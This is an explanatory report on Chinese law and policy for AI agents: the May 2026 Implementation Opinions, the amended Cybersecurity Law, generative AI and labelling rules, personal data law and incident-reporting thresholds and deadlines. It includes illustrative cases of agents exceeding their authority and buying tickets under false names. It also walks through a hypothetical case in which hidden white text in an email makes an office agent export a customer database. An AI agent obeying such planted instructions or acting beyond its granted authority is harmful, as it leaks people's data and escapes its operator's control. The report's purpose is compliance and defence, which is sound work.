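# China's rules for AI agents and the safety duties of those who deploy them

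## Background: agents, rule-makers and the call for monitoring, warning and response

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by taking actions. It plans steps, operates other programs to carry them out, checks the results and continues until it has finished or failed. Chinese companies offer agents as phone assistants, as helpers that manage a device and as cloud services. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a national policy document devoted to agents alone, and standards, notices and warnings about agents also appeared that year.

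These texts differ greatly in legal force. Some bind companies, which can be fined for breaking them, while others only advise companies or instruct officials to draft new rules. Many include the demand that someone monitor AI systems, warn when a risk appears and be ready to step in. Xi Jinping, general secretary of the Communist Party, made that demand about AI in general in April 2025, a year before China had a national policy specifically for agents.

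### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot answers a question with text, and a person decides what to do with it. If a user asks for the cheapest evening train from Beijing to Xi'an, the chatbot explains how to find one. An agent with the right access can open the ticketing app, log in as the user, compare the trains, pay, and add the trip to a calendar. To do this, it needs permission to use accounts and files, tools such as a browser or a payment interface, and a memory that carries information from one step to the next.

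Agents can therefore cause harm faster. A false sentence does damage only if someone believes it and acts on it, whereas an agent may mistakenly send money or delete a file before anyone has checked. Agents also read material written by strangers, such as web pages and incoming mail. An attacker can plant instructions there, hoping the agent will follow them. Engineers call this technique prompt injection.

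The official Chinese definition comes from the policy document of May 2026, the Implementation Opinions on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives it in English as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". Perception here means taking in a screen, a document or a sensor reading. Memory keeps information between steps or sessions, decision-making selects the next step, and execution means carrying out that step. Interaction covers exchanges with people, software and other agents. The bilingual text that the newsletter Sinocism published also describes agents as an important form of AI products and services, which suggests that the drafters saw them as part of a category China already regulates.

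The national definition sets no minimum degree of autonomy and lists no tools, so a phone assistant that orders lunch and a program that schedules a factory's machines can both fall under it. Some fields have narrower definitions. *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a report on agents in government by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and Peking University, describes an agent as a system, embedded in public administration, that perceives its surroundings, decides independently, calls tools and executes tasks. This description explicitly includes calling tools, which engineers often treat as the defining feature of an agent, while the national definition only implies it.

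Officials trace the risks of agents to two features, their high autonomy and their high permissions. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official of that agency named three dangers that follow from them:

- **Privacy leaks (隐私泄露).** An agent with access to a mailbox or a photo library passes private material to someone who should not have it.
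- **Unauthorised actions (越权操作).** An agent goes beyond the authority its user gave it, for instance by sending a letter it had orders only to draft.
- **Loss of control over behaviour (行为失控).** An agent acts in ways that its operator did not intend and cannot readily stop.

The examples are illustrations and did not come from the official. The three dangers can also occur together. For example, an agent that obeys a planted instruction to forward a customer list leaks data, exceeds its authority and escapes its operator's control.

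### Regulators, roles and the word 安全

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the lead regulator of online services and AI. It is a state agency that issues rules and punishes breaches of them, and it also serves a commission of the Communist Party under a second name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms, devices and industry, which gives it authority over phones sold with an agent installed. MIIT also promotes the technology it supervises. Its *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, an industrial policy for AI in factories that the CAC co-signed under its Party name, particularly emphasises agents across a range of manufacturing industries.

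TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes most of the technical standards under CAC guidance. It has no power to punish anyone, but regulators and companies use its documents to decide what counts as adequate protection. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planner, joined the CAC and MIIT in issuing the agent policy of May 2026. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, has taken a growing part in the public discussion of AI risk.

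Chinese rules usually assign duties by role. A developer trains the model or builds the agent, a service provider offers the agent to others, often on top of a model that another company developed, and a user gives it tasks. If a travel company builds a booking agent on an AI laboratory's model, the laboratory is a developer, the travel company is the service provider and probably also a developer, and the traveller is the user. The rules have no single term for a deployer, meaning whoever puts an agent into use for others or in its own operations. A hospital that runs an agent only for its own staff is a deployer, but a Chinese text may call it a user or an operator, or have no term for it, and its duties depend on which term is used.

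Some guidance is written specifically for deployers. In October 2025 the CAC and the NDRC published the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2025) for public bodies that install large models. The guidelines let each body choose its own model and supplier.

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) is hard to translate because it covers both safety, which is protection from accidental harm, and security, which is protection from deliberate harm. In a note to the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), the translators explain that they chose "safety", "security" or both case by case. An agent that wipes a database because it misread an instruction is a 安全 problem, and so is an agent that a hacker has taken over. The word also appears in the name of the Ministry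 of State Security and in the phrase for "political security". When a Chinese leader asks for AI that is 安全, the request may cover anything from software faults to espionage and hostile propaganda, and readers can only tell which from the context.

### The ladder of rules

China has no general AI statute. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for faster work on AI legislation in its 2026 legislative plan, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. Until such a law exists, anyone who deploys an agent has to read several kinds of document.

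| Kind of document | Who issues it | Example | Can it carry penalties? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, amended with effect from 1 January 2026 | Yes, of every kind |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | The State Council | Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 2025 | Yes, except detention |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | Ministries and agencies such as the CAC | Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, 2023 | Yes, within narrow limits |
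| Policy opinion (意见) | The Party leadership, the State Council or ministries | Implementation Opinions on agents, May 2026 | No |
| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | Yes, through the laws that enforce it |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security for generative AI services | Not by itself |
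| Technical guidance | TC260 and similar bodies | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | No |

Under the Administrative Penalties Law, only laws, regulations and formal rules may create penalties. In a departmental rule, a ministry can restate the penalties of a higher law in more detail. If no higher law covers the conduct, the ministry can add only a warning, public criticism or a fine, which the State Council generally caps at 100,000 yuan. Large fines and orders to close a business therefore nearly always rest on a statute or a State Council regulation, even when a lower-ranking document describes the duty that the company broke in more detail.

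A mandatory standard is a technical document, but the Standardization Law forbids anyone to sell a product or provide a service that falls short of it, and consumer and product-quality laws set the penalties. A recommended standard is voluntary unless a regulation cites it, a contract includes it, or a company publicly declares that it complies. Regulators can also check a service against a recommended standard before filing, the procedure by which a provider registers a model or algorithm with the authorities. Industry bodies write standards too. *基于大模型的智能体应用场景能力要求* (2025), a voluntary standard from the Internet Society of China, sets out what agents built on large models should be able to do in various applications. It took effect on 26 January 2026, months before the national policy on agents.

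Policy opinions are the hardest to classify. They are not legally binding and create no offences or fines, but officials treat them as orders. OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* calls them "directive roadmaps" in practice, with compliance expected from ministries, enterprises and research institutes. This overstates the obligation on private firms, which face no sanction for ignoring an opinion, but it fairly describes how the bureaucracy responds. In response to an opinion, ministries write rules, local governments set targets, and state bodies buy or avoid certain products. For companies, an opinion is mainly useful as a forecast of what may later become binding.

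### From the Politburo to the October 2026 guidelines

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's body of two dozen senior leaders, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), is mostly about chips, basic research, data and industrial use. Near the end, Xi turned to "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked officials to speed up work on laws, policies, application norms and ethical rules, and to "construct systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". The aim was to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

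Study sessions do not make law, but the general secretary uses them to signal his preferences to industry and the bureaucracy, as the analyst Paul Triolo put it in DigiChina's *Forum*. This signal was unusually detailed. The Party's Third Plenum of 2024 had spoken only of setting up oversight systems to ensure AI safety. The consultancy Concordia AI, in its newsletter AI Safety in China, judged the new wording one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in any high-level Chinese document up to then. Concordia AI also noted that the rest of the account was general. The account did not mention agents, generative AI or any other particular type of system.

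The vocabulary was already familiar to Chinese officials. The Emergency Response Law, the general statute on disasters and accidents, has chapters on monitoring and early warning and on emergency response, and the Cybersecurity Law covers both in one chapter. Xi used similar terms at a later Politburo session on natural disasters. In the translation from CSIS's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十五次集体学习时强调 着力提高防范应对自然灾害能力 切实维护人民群众生命财产安全*, he asked for stronger monitoring and early warning and better emergency plans. The approach to AI thus resembles flood control, in that authorities assume some failures will happen and prepare to notice them early and limit the damage.

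Four months after the AI session, the State Council issued its "AI+" Opinions, a plan to bring AI into nearly every part of the economy and society. Under the plan, adoption of new-generation smart terminals, agents and similar applications is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Chinese text, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), combines terminals and agents in one figure and contains no method for calculating it, so a person who owns an AI phone but never uses its agent might count as an adopter. The targets are best read as a statement of how widely the government wants such products to spread.

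In the same document, the State Council also called for progress on AI legislation and better systems of security assessment and filing, and it took up the three-part system of monitoring, warning and response. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* highlights the document's tiered approach to governance, in which requirements are more or less strict depending on the field of use and the possible harm. The document sets two deadlines for its adoption target but none for these safety tasks.

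Local governments acted quickly on the national goal. In December 2025 Chongqing, a municipality of some 30 million people, brought it forward by a year. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) aims for adoption above 70% in 2026 and above 80% in 2027. The plan is what Chinese law calls a normative document, which cannot create penalties. But it shows that an opinion can still influence local government, since district officials in Chongqing now have a figure to meet.

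In May 2026 the CAC linked agents to the three-part system. When explaining the new Implementation Opinions to reporters, its official cited Xi's words from the study session and presented the document as a way of carrying out the "AI+" plan. In July Xi returned to the subject at the World AI Conference. People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) quotes him asking how safety can be assured when algorithms take part in decisions, a question that applies more closely to agents than anything in the 2025 account.

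The most concrete proposal came from the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, in an article for the CAC's magazine in September 2026. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) links the article to the 15th Five-Year Plan and its programme for modernising the national security system. Chen listed six risks, and the extracts in JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) show how far 安全 can stretch:

- deepfakes and automated accounts that threaten political security;
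- AI that finds software flaws and strings them into attacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as his examples;
- espionage and leaks of sensitive data;
- foreign control of key technology;
- strain on social governance, including the question of who answers for an automated decision;
- a new form of warfare.

In discussing espionage and leaks, Chen wrote that open-source agent tools such as the widely used OpenClaw, nicknamed "lobster" in China, had structural problems that could let outsiders take remote control of a device's management permissions and could leak users' sensitive information.

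Chen wanted a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risk. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the minister called for closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, specific laws on AI research, development, application and oversight, and an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. The platform would carry out two of Xi's three parts. Chen's signed article carries weight because it appeared in the regulator's own magazine and closely followed the Politburo's wording. But it is neither a law nor a government decision, and Chen's ministry is not the lead regulator of AI.

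On 9 October 2026 state media released the broadest of these documents. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, the highest-ranking pair of bodies that issues policy in China, issued it jointly. It covers "new quality productive forces", the leadership's term for growth driven by advanced technology. Most of the 19 numbered items in the official text, Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), concern research, industry, energy, finance and talent.

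The tenth item is devoted to AI. It calls for full implementation of "AI+", the use of AI to transform traditional industries, and faster adoption of intelligent vehicles, AI phones and computers, and humanoid robots. It also covers basic theory, computing power, algorithms, data, and national bases for pilot testing. Only its last sentence is about AI safety. That sentence repeats Xi's formula of April 2025 almost word for word, calling for systems for technical monitoring, risk early warning and emergency response, and for ensuring that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. Elsewhere the document encourages the use of AI in scientific research, and the fifteenth item calls for stronger governance of AI and biology, more joint supervision across departments and fewer on-site inspections.

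The text never uses the word for agent, 智能体. It also doesn't mention Chen's supervision platform, set a deadline for the three-part system, or name a ministry that must build it. In Zhongxin Jingwei's *国家发展改革委：人工智能是发展新质生产力、建设现代化产业体系的核心支撑* (2026), an NDRC official who explained the document the same day presented the system as AI's "safety guarantee", alongside laws, policies, application norms and ethical rules still to be completed. The October guidelines thus give the demand higher political standing without adding to its content. They direct regions and departments, and impose no new legal duty on companies that deploy agents.

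### What monitoring, warning and response involve

None of these high-level texts defines monitoring, warning and response for an agent or divides the work between the state and companies. The practical meaning of these terms has to come from the nature of the task, the May 2026 policy and cybersecurity law. A wholesaler whose agent pays suppliers' invoices can serve as an example.

Monitoring means recording what the agent does and comparing it with what it is allowed to do. The wholesaler would log each task, the files the agent opened, the tools it used, the permission it relied on and the result, since warning and response depend largely on these records. Software would then flag unusual activity, such as a payment to an account the firm has never used. The Implementation Opinions encourage the development of tools for such "behavioral anomaly detection", in Sinocism's translation.

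Early warning means passing a signal to someone who can act on it while there is still time. Inside the firm, that could mean holding the payment and alerting a finance officer. The agent's supplier might discover that a forged invoice can trigger such payments and tell all its customers. Unlike either company, the state can collect reports from many firms, recognise that they describe the same attack, and publish an alert.

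Emergency response begins when harm has started or is imminent. The wholesaler stops the agent, withdraws its passwords and payment rights, preserves the logs, recovers what money it can, informs those affected and reports to the authorities where the law requires it. It restarts the agent only after it has found and fixed the cause. The policy of May 2026 calls for the ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's non-compliant behaviour. Recovery is easy to neglect, but if the wholesaler stops an agent halfway through a hundred payments, someone still has to find out which ones went through.

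The Cybersecurity Law divides the work most clearly between companies and the state. Companies that run networks must monitor and record how those networks operate, keep logs, prepare emergency plans, and respond to incidents and report them. The state runs the national system for pooling information and issuing warnings, coordinates the response to serious incidents, and can require a company to deal with a risk. Chen's platform would be the state's responsibility. On this reading, a deployer must monitor its own agent, give its users the first warning and make the first response, while the authorities handle whatever goes beyond one company.

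These duties fit AI agents imperfectly because lawmakers designed them around network attacks, leaks and breakdowns. If an agent makes a ruinous purchase with a valid password while every component of the system works as designed, the purchase may set off no alarm and may not look like a cybersecurity incident. The demand for "technical monitoring" of AI seems to go further than the existing duty to monitor networks, but no official text on the three-part system specifies how much further.

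### "Orderly" beside "safe and controllable"

Chinese documents pair two principles that English readers easily confuse. "Safe and controllable" (安全可控) means that the agent must be reliable and remain under human control. The Implementation Opinions treat this as a minimum requirement from research through deployment to promotion. "Orderly" (有序) describes how the technology spreads: at what pace, in what sequence and under which rules.

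Under the heading "standardized and orderly", the May 2026 policy applies the second principle to agents. It calls for governance that fits existing laws, relies partly on industry self-discipline and has clear red lines. It also calls for applications to advance step by step, from easy cases to difficult ones. A company could violate this principle even with a well-controlled agent, for example by releasing it in hospitals before anyone had tried it in less dangerous settings. It could also follow the principle by rolling an agent out gradually, yet still fail on control because nobody can stop the agent.

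"Orderly" also has an economic sense. At the Politburo session Xi wanted the "healthy and orderly development" of AI, and the October 2026 guidelines describe the disorder the leadership has in mind as blind investment, industrial bubbles, and localities all rushing into the same field. That document applies the phrase "healthy and orderly" to drones and commercial spaceflight and "safe, reliable and controllable" to AI, but its warnings against bubbles cover every new technology. In the same passage, the Party promises to hold officials strictly responsible for major losses from such rushes. Those officials also have adoption targets to meet, and Chongqing's target for the end of 2026 is already 70%.

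## The binding laws that already apply to an agent service

China's main laws on networks, personal data and AI content date from before agents became common. They still apply to agents because they define whom they cover by activity: running a network, offering generated content to the public, or handling personal information. A company that offers a travel-booking agent usually does all three, and each activity brings its own duties.

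### The Cybersecurity Law as amended

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, has the widest reach. Article 76 defines a network operator as anyone who owns or manages a network or provides network services. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), an English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines a network as any system of computers or other terminals that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges or processes information. The definitions set no minimum size and do not require that outsiders have access to the system. An agent provider is therefore a network operator, and so is a hospital that runs an agent on its own servers for its own staff.

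The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The amendment added Article 20, which Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) described as part of a shift to more sector-specific regulation. Under Article 20 the state supports AI research and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment as well as security supervision". These are all tasks for the state, so a company cannot breach the article by running an agent badly. JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide from Japan's trade-promotion agency, treats the article as a statement of principle that puts no direct duty on most companies. Article 20 does give regulators a statutory basis for future AI rules, and a legal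 overview from the University of Hong Kong predicts that companies will face safety assessments, algorithm filing and ethics review as a result. Some companies already face these requirements under older rules.

The enforceable duties are in older articles that the amendment renumbered. Under Article 23, operators must name a person responsible for cybersecurity, guard against attacks, classify and back up data, and use technical means to monitor and record "network operational status and cybersecurity incidents". They must keep the relevant network logs for at least six months. The required protection follows a five-level scheme, in which the level rises with the harm a successful attack could do.

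It is unclear which of an agent's records count as network logs, because Article 23 does not mention instructions, tool calls or intermediate steps. An ordinary log might show that a server sent a large file to an unfamiliar address at 9:12 a.m., but not necessarily which email the agent had read just before or whose permission it was using. A deployer could therefore keep every log that the article plainly covers and still be unable to reconstruct why its agent sent the file.

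Article 27 requires operators to have an emergency plan, deal promptly with weaknesses and attacks, and, when an incident occurs, activate the plan, limit the damage and report to the authorities. Under Article 24, a supplier that discovers a security defect in its product must fix it at once, inform users and report it. This duty very probably applies if a supplier learns that hidden text on a web page can take over its agent, even if nobody has yet carried out such an attack. Under Article 58, provincial authorities that find a serious risk can summon the company's head for an interview, and the company must then correct the problem.

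Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, large banks and telecom networks, must also hold regular emergency drills under Article 36 and test their network security at least once a year under Article 40. If a grid company buys an agent that may affect national security, Article 37 requires a national security review of the purchase.

Article 61 sets the fines for breaches of Articles 23 and 27:

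| Breach or consequence | Fine for the operator (yuan) | Fine for responsible individuals (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to perform the duties | Order to correct and a warning; optional fine of 10,000–50,000 | None |
| Refusal to correct, or harm to cybersecurity | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| Severe consequences, such as a large-scale data leak | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 |
| Exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions | 2 million–10 million | 200,000–1 million |

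The upper penalty tiers are the main change. In a commentary on the amendment, Fang Yu notes that the old maximum fine for critical infrastructure was 1 million yuan and that lawmakers added large data leaks as a ground for heavier punishment. The law does not set the number of records that makes a leak "large-scale". The amendment also extended the law's reach abroad, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). Under Article 77, foreign organisations that endanger China's cybersecurity are liable, and in severe cases the police may freeze their assets. A foreign agent provider may therefore be liable even if it has no office in China.

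### Generative AI services: assessment, filing and unlawful output

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, and the measures took effect on 15 August. Under Article 2, they apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 22 extends this to services offered through a programming interface. An AI travel agent that serves the public and explains its choices in writing falls under the measures even if the travel company rents the underlying model from an AI laboratory. The measures probably don't cover a program that only moves crates in a warehouse.

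The main entry requirement is in Article 17, under which a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" needs a security assessment and must file its algorithm with the CAC. The phrase comes from internet regulation, where it originally described forums, chat groups, live streams and similar services through which people can spread views or organise. The filing procedure is in the algorithm rules that took effect in March 2022, which Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated into English for DigiChina. The consultancy Asia Growth Partners traces the filing requirement in all the later AI measures to those rules.

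Under the 2022 rules, a provider has ten working days from the start of its service to file its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment. The practice is stricter for generative AI. Provincial offices of the CAC examine a model before its public launch, while a service that calls an already filed model usually goes through a lighter registration. It is unclear whether a company that adds booking tools to a filed chatbot needs a fresh assessment, since the model is the same but the product can now spend a customer's money. The 2023 measures do not list new tools or permissions as a reason for one, but a careful provider would ask the provincial office.

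Once the service is running, Article 14 (in the English text held by the legal database CYRILLA) requires a provider that finds illegal content to promptly stop generating or transmitting it, remove it, correct the fault by means such as further model training, and report to the authorities. If someone uses the service for illegal activity, the provider must warn them, restrict or end their service, keep records and report the activity. Article 15 also requires a complaints channel.

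These duties concern content and users, but agents also take actions. Suppose a user asks for one concert ticket and the agent buys forty through accounts it has opened under false names. The agent has produced no forbidden text, and the user has asked for nothing illegal. A regulator could interpret Article 14 broadly enough to cover this, or apply consumer law or the ban on false identities. But the measures contain no express duty to stop an unlawful action and retrain the agent that took it.

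The penalties under Article 21 are those in the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the law on scientific progress. If those laws set no penalty for a violation, the regulator can warn or publicly criticise the provider, order it to correct the violation and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

### Labels on what the agent writes

In March 2025 the CAC, MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Under Article 2, the measures apply to providers already covered by the rules on algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI. Deep synthesis is the regulators' term for generated or altered text, voices, faces and scenes. An accompanying mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, sets out the technical form of the labels.

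Article 3 distinguishes labels that people can readily notice, such as a line of text or a spoken notice, from hidden labels in a file's data. Article 4 requires visible labels for the services named in Article 17 of the 2022 deep synthesis provisions, where the public might mistake the result for human work. These services include dialogue and writing that imitate a person. If a user can download, copy or export the content, the file must also carry the visible label. Article 5 requires hidden data that identify the content as generated and name the provider. Under Article 9, a provider may supply content without a visible label if the user asks for it, but it must first explain the user's responsibility and keep a record for at least six months.

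The labeling measures were written for a person who looks at generated content and then decides whether to publish it. An agent can skip that review. When it writes to a landlord and sends the message from the user's account, only the user sees the label in the agent's window, and the user already knows the message was generated. The duty to label exported content arguably covers the message. Article 10 separately requires users who post generated content on a platform to declare it, but it does not specify what happens when the agent posts unprompted. The agencies also issued these measures by notice rather than by ministerial order, so the sanction for a missing label has to come from the underlying rules and mandatory standard.

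### Personal information when an agent reads other apps

A phone agent that reads the screen collects whatever the screen shows. Suppose a user asks it to check a group chat with six friends for the time of a dinner. The agent also reads their names, a home address and a remark about one friend's illness. If the provider's servers process the screen image, the provider is handling information about seven people, and only the user has given any consent.

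Article 43 of the Cybersecurity Law requires an operator to publish why and how it collects personal information, get consent from the people concerned and collect nothing unrelated to its service. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is more detailed. Article 6 limits collection to the minimum that the purpose requires. Article 13 allows a company to handle personal information without consent in some cases, such as when a contract with the person makes it necessary, but the friends have no contract with the agent's provider. Article 28 classes health, finances, biometric data, precise movements and the data of children under 14 as sensitive, and Article 29 requires separate consent for them. Article 55 requires a written impact assessment before a company handles sensitive information or passes personal information to another company.

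Article 72 exempts the user, because the law doesn't apply to individuals who handle information for personal or family matters, but it doesn't extend that exemption to the company. Article 24 of the State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations partly addresses the company's position. If automated collection unavoidably picks up unnecessary information, or information without the required consent, the company must delete or anonymise it. An agent could find the dinner time, discard the screen image and keep only the calendar entry. Storing every image to improve the provider's model would be much harder to defend. Under Article 18 of the regulations, anyone who uses automated tools to visit other services must assess the effect on those services and may not break into or disrupt them.

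Regulators already apply the minimum-collection rule to AI features. People's Daily described a Beijing app that reported which other apps its users installed and removed, even when nobody was using it. The app's AI portrait function also required storage access it did not need. The CAC treated both practices as excessive collection and fined the company.

When a business uses a supplier's agent, the business normally decides why and how the agent handles the data, and the supplier acts on its behalf. Article 21 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires the business to sign a contract with the supplier and supervise it. If data leaks, Article 57 requires the business to act immediately and notify both the authorities and the people affected, however few they are. The business need not notify those people if its measures effectively prevent harm, unless the authorities decide otherwise.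 The notice must describe the leaked information, the cause, the possible harm and what people can do to protect themselves. Under Article 66, serious breaches of the law can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover, far more than the Cybersecurity Law's maximum.

### Reporting a cybersecurity incident

For years the Cybersecurity Law required operators to report incidents "in accordance with regulations", but no general rule set out when or to whom. The CAC filled this gap with the National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, published in September 2025 and in force since 1 November. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) explains that the measures add procedure and deadlines to existing duties under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law,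 and create no new substantive duty.

In its explanation of the measures, the CAC defines an incident as an event that affects a network or information system, or the data or business applications in it, and has negative consequences for the country, society or the economy. The cause may be human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a defect or failure in software or hardware, force majeure or something similar. The measures sort incidents into four grades, and an operator has to report only the top three: particularly major, major and relatively large.

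An annex sets thresholds for each grade. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) translates it in full. These are the thresholds most likely to matter for an agent:

| Grade | People whose personal information leaks | Direct economic loss | Complete outage of critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | More than 100 million | More than 100 million yuan | More than 6 hours |
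| Major | More than 10 million | More than 20 million yuan | More than 1 hour |
| Relatively large | More than 1 million | More than 5 million yuan | More than 10 minutes |
| General | Below these thresholds | Below these thresholds | Below these thresholds |

An incident needs to meet only one threshold, and a figure exactly equal to the threshold counts. Other thresholds cover, for example, hacked websites, disruption to water, transport or medical care, and leaks of "important data", the legal category for data whose loss could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Each reportable grade also covers other incidents of comparable gravity, so the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the listed cases as examples. A company with 900,000 leaked records may therefore still have to report the leak.

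Deadlines depend on who runs the affected system:

| Operator | First report goes to | Latest time | Next step for major and particularly major incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical information infrastructure | The department that protects the infrastructure, and the police | 1 hour | These inform the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within 30 minutes |
| Central Party and state bodies and units directly under them | The cyberspace office of their own department | 2 hours | That office informs the CAC within 1 hour |
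| All others, including most companies | The provincial cyberspace office | 4 hours | That office informs the CAC within 1 hour |

An operator must also follow any reporting rules in its industry and report suspected crimes to the police. The CAC has set up a hotline (12387), a website, a WeChat mini-program and account, an email address and a fax line.

Article 7 of the measures requires the report to identify the organisation and the affected system, and to give the time, place, type and severity of the incident, the damage so far and the steps already taken. The report must also cover the expected course of events, the suspected cause, leads for tracing an attacker, planned measures, requests for help and how the operator has secured the scene. An operator that cannot establish the cause or likely effects in time may first send only the basic details, the damage and its response. *National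 Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, China Law Library's English translation, requires the rest within 24 hours. Morgan Lewis mentions a later supplement but no 24-hour limit. Until a company has checked the Chinese text, it is safer to plan for 24 hours.

Under Article 8, the operator must submit a review within 30 days of resolving the incident. The review covers the cause, the response, the damage, who was responsible, the corrections and the lessons. An operator faces heavier penalties if its late, missing or false report leads to serious harm. It may receive a lighter penalty or none if it had reasonable protection, limited the damage and reported on time.

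### A misled office agent, hour by hour

A furniture retailer in Hangzhou lets an agent sort its sales mailbox, look up orders in the customer database and send replies. The retailer is an ordinary company, and its database is not critical infrastructure.

- **09:12.** An email arrives that looks like a delivery complaint. White text on a white background instructs the reader to export the customer list and send it to an outside address. The agent treats the text as part of its task and sends the file. No employee has noticed.
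- **10:00.** Monitoring software flags the transfer, and an employee confirms that it was not legitimate. The company now knows of an incident. Under Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law it activates its emergency plan. Staff stop the agent, withdraw its access to mail and the database, and save the logs and the malicious email.
- **10:40.** The database team finds names, telephone numbers and addresses of 1.2 million people in the file. That exceeds 1 million, so the incident is relatively large and the report is compulsory.
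- **11:00.** If the system were critical infrastructure, the first report would be due by now. A central state body would have until noon.
- **14:00.** The four hours end. By this time the company must have informed the Zhejiang provincial cyberspace office. It may send a short report if it still doesn't know how the agent was deceived. It also goes to the police, since someone has obtained personal data by trickery.
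- **The same afternoon.** Article 57 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires notice to customers, who may soon receive calls from fraudsters with their order details. The company cannot assume that a request to delete the file has removed the danger.
- **The next day.** The company sends the missing details, including the hidden instruction and the permissions that let the agent obey it.
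- **Within 30 days of closing the incident.** It submits its review. A useful one would explain why an agent that answered complaints could export the whole database at all.

The hardest period is between 10:00 and 10:40. In China Law Library's translation, the operator must assess and report an incident on becoming aware of it, which suggests that the reporting period starts before anyone has counted the records. If the count took five hours, a company that waited for the result would miss the deadline. It makes sense to send a provisional report once a figure above 1 million looks likely.

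If the file instead held 40,000 records and the leak caused little loss, the incident would normally be classed as general, and the four-hour rule would not apply. The retailer would still have to notify customers and the authorities under Article 57. If fraudsters used those records to redirect 6 million yuan in payments, the loss could make the incident relatively large, though the thresholds include no method for deciding which losses are direct. If the file covered 12 million people, the incident would be major, and the provincial office would have an hour to inform the CAC. Even a small file could trigger the reporting duty if it contained important data and the leak seriously threatened national security or social stability.

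Article 5 of the measures requires operators to ensure, by contract or other means, that their security and maintenance contractors report incidents promptly and help with the official report. The agent's supplier might not count as either kind of contractor if it only rents out the agent. If the supplier's monitoring team saw the transfer at 09:15 and told nobody until evening, the retailer would lose most of a day. The retailer should therefore include a notification deadline well short of four hours in its contract with the supplier.

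### Harm that is not a cybersecurity incident

The law fits the Hangzhou case well because an outsider attacked the company and data left its system. It is less clear whether the law covers a ruinous purchase made with a valid password, for example if a factory's purchasing agent misread a stock report and ordered 8 million yuan of steel that the factory could not use.

On a broad reading, this is an incident, because the misreading is a software defect, the false order damages a business application, and the loss exceeds 5 million yuan. On a narrow reading, the purchasing system did what an authorised user told it to do, and the factory just made a bad purchase. Article 76 of the Cybersecurity Law gives some support to the narrow reading, because it defines cybersecurity as the ability to keep networks stable and to protect the integrity, secrecy and availability of their data. But the definition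 also includes accidents, which supports the broad reading. The narrow reading seems closer to what the drafters intended, but a company that relied on it after a large loss would be taking a risk.

The rules leave a clearer gap for small harms. An agent might delete a family's only copies of their photographs, or send details of a worker's medical appointment to the whole office. The second case may be a leak under the Personal Information Protection Law. Both cases fall far below the reporting thresholds, as could each of thousands of similar cases at different companies. These rules do not guarantee that any authority would learn of the pattern, although an early-warning system would need that information.

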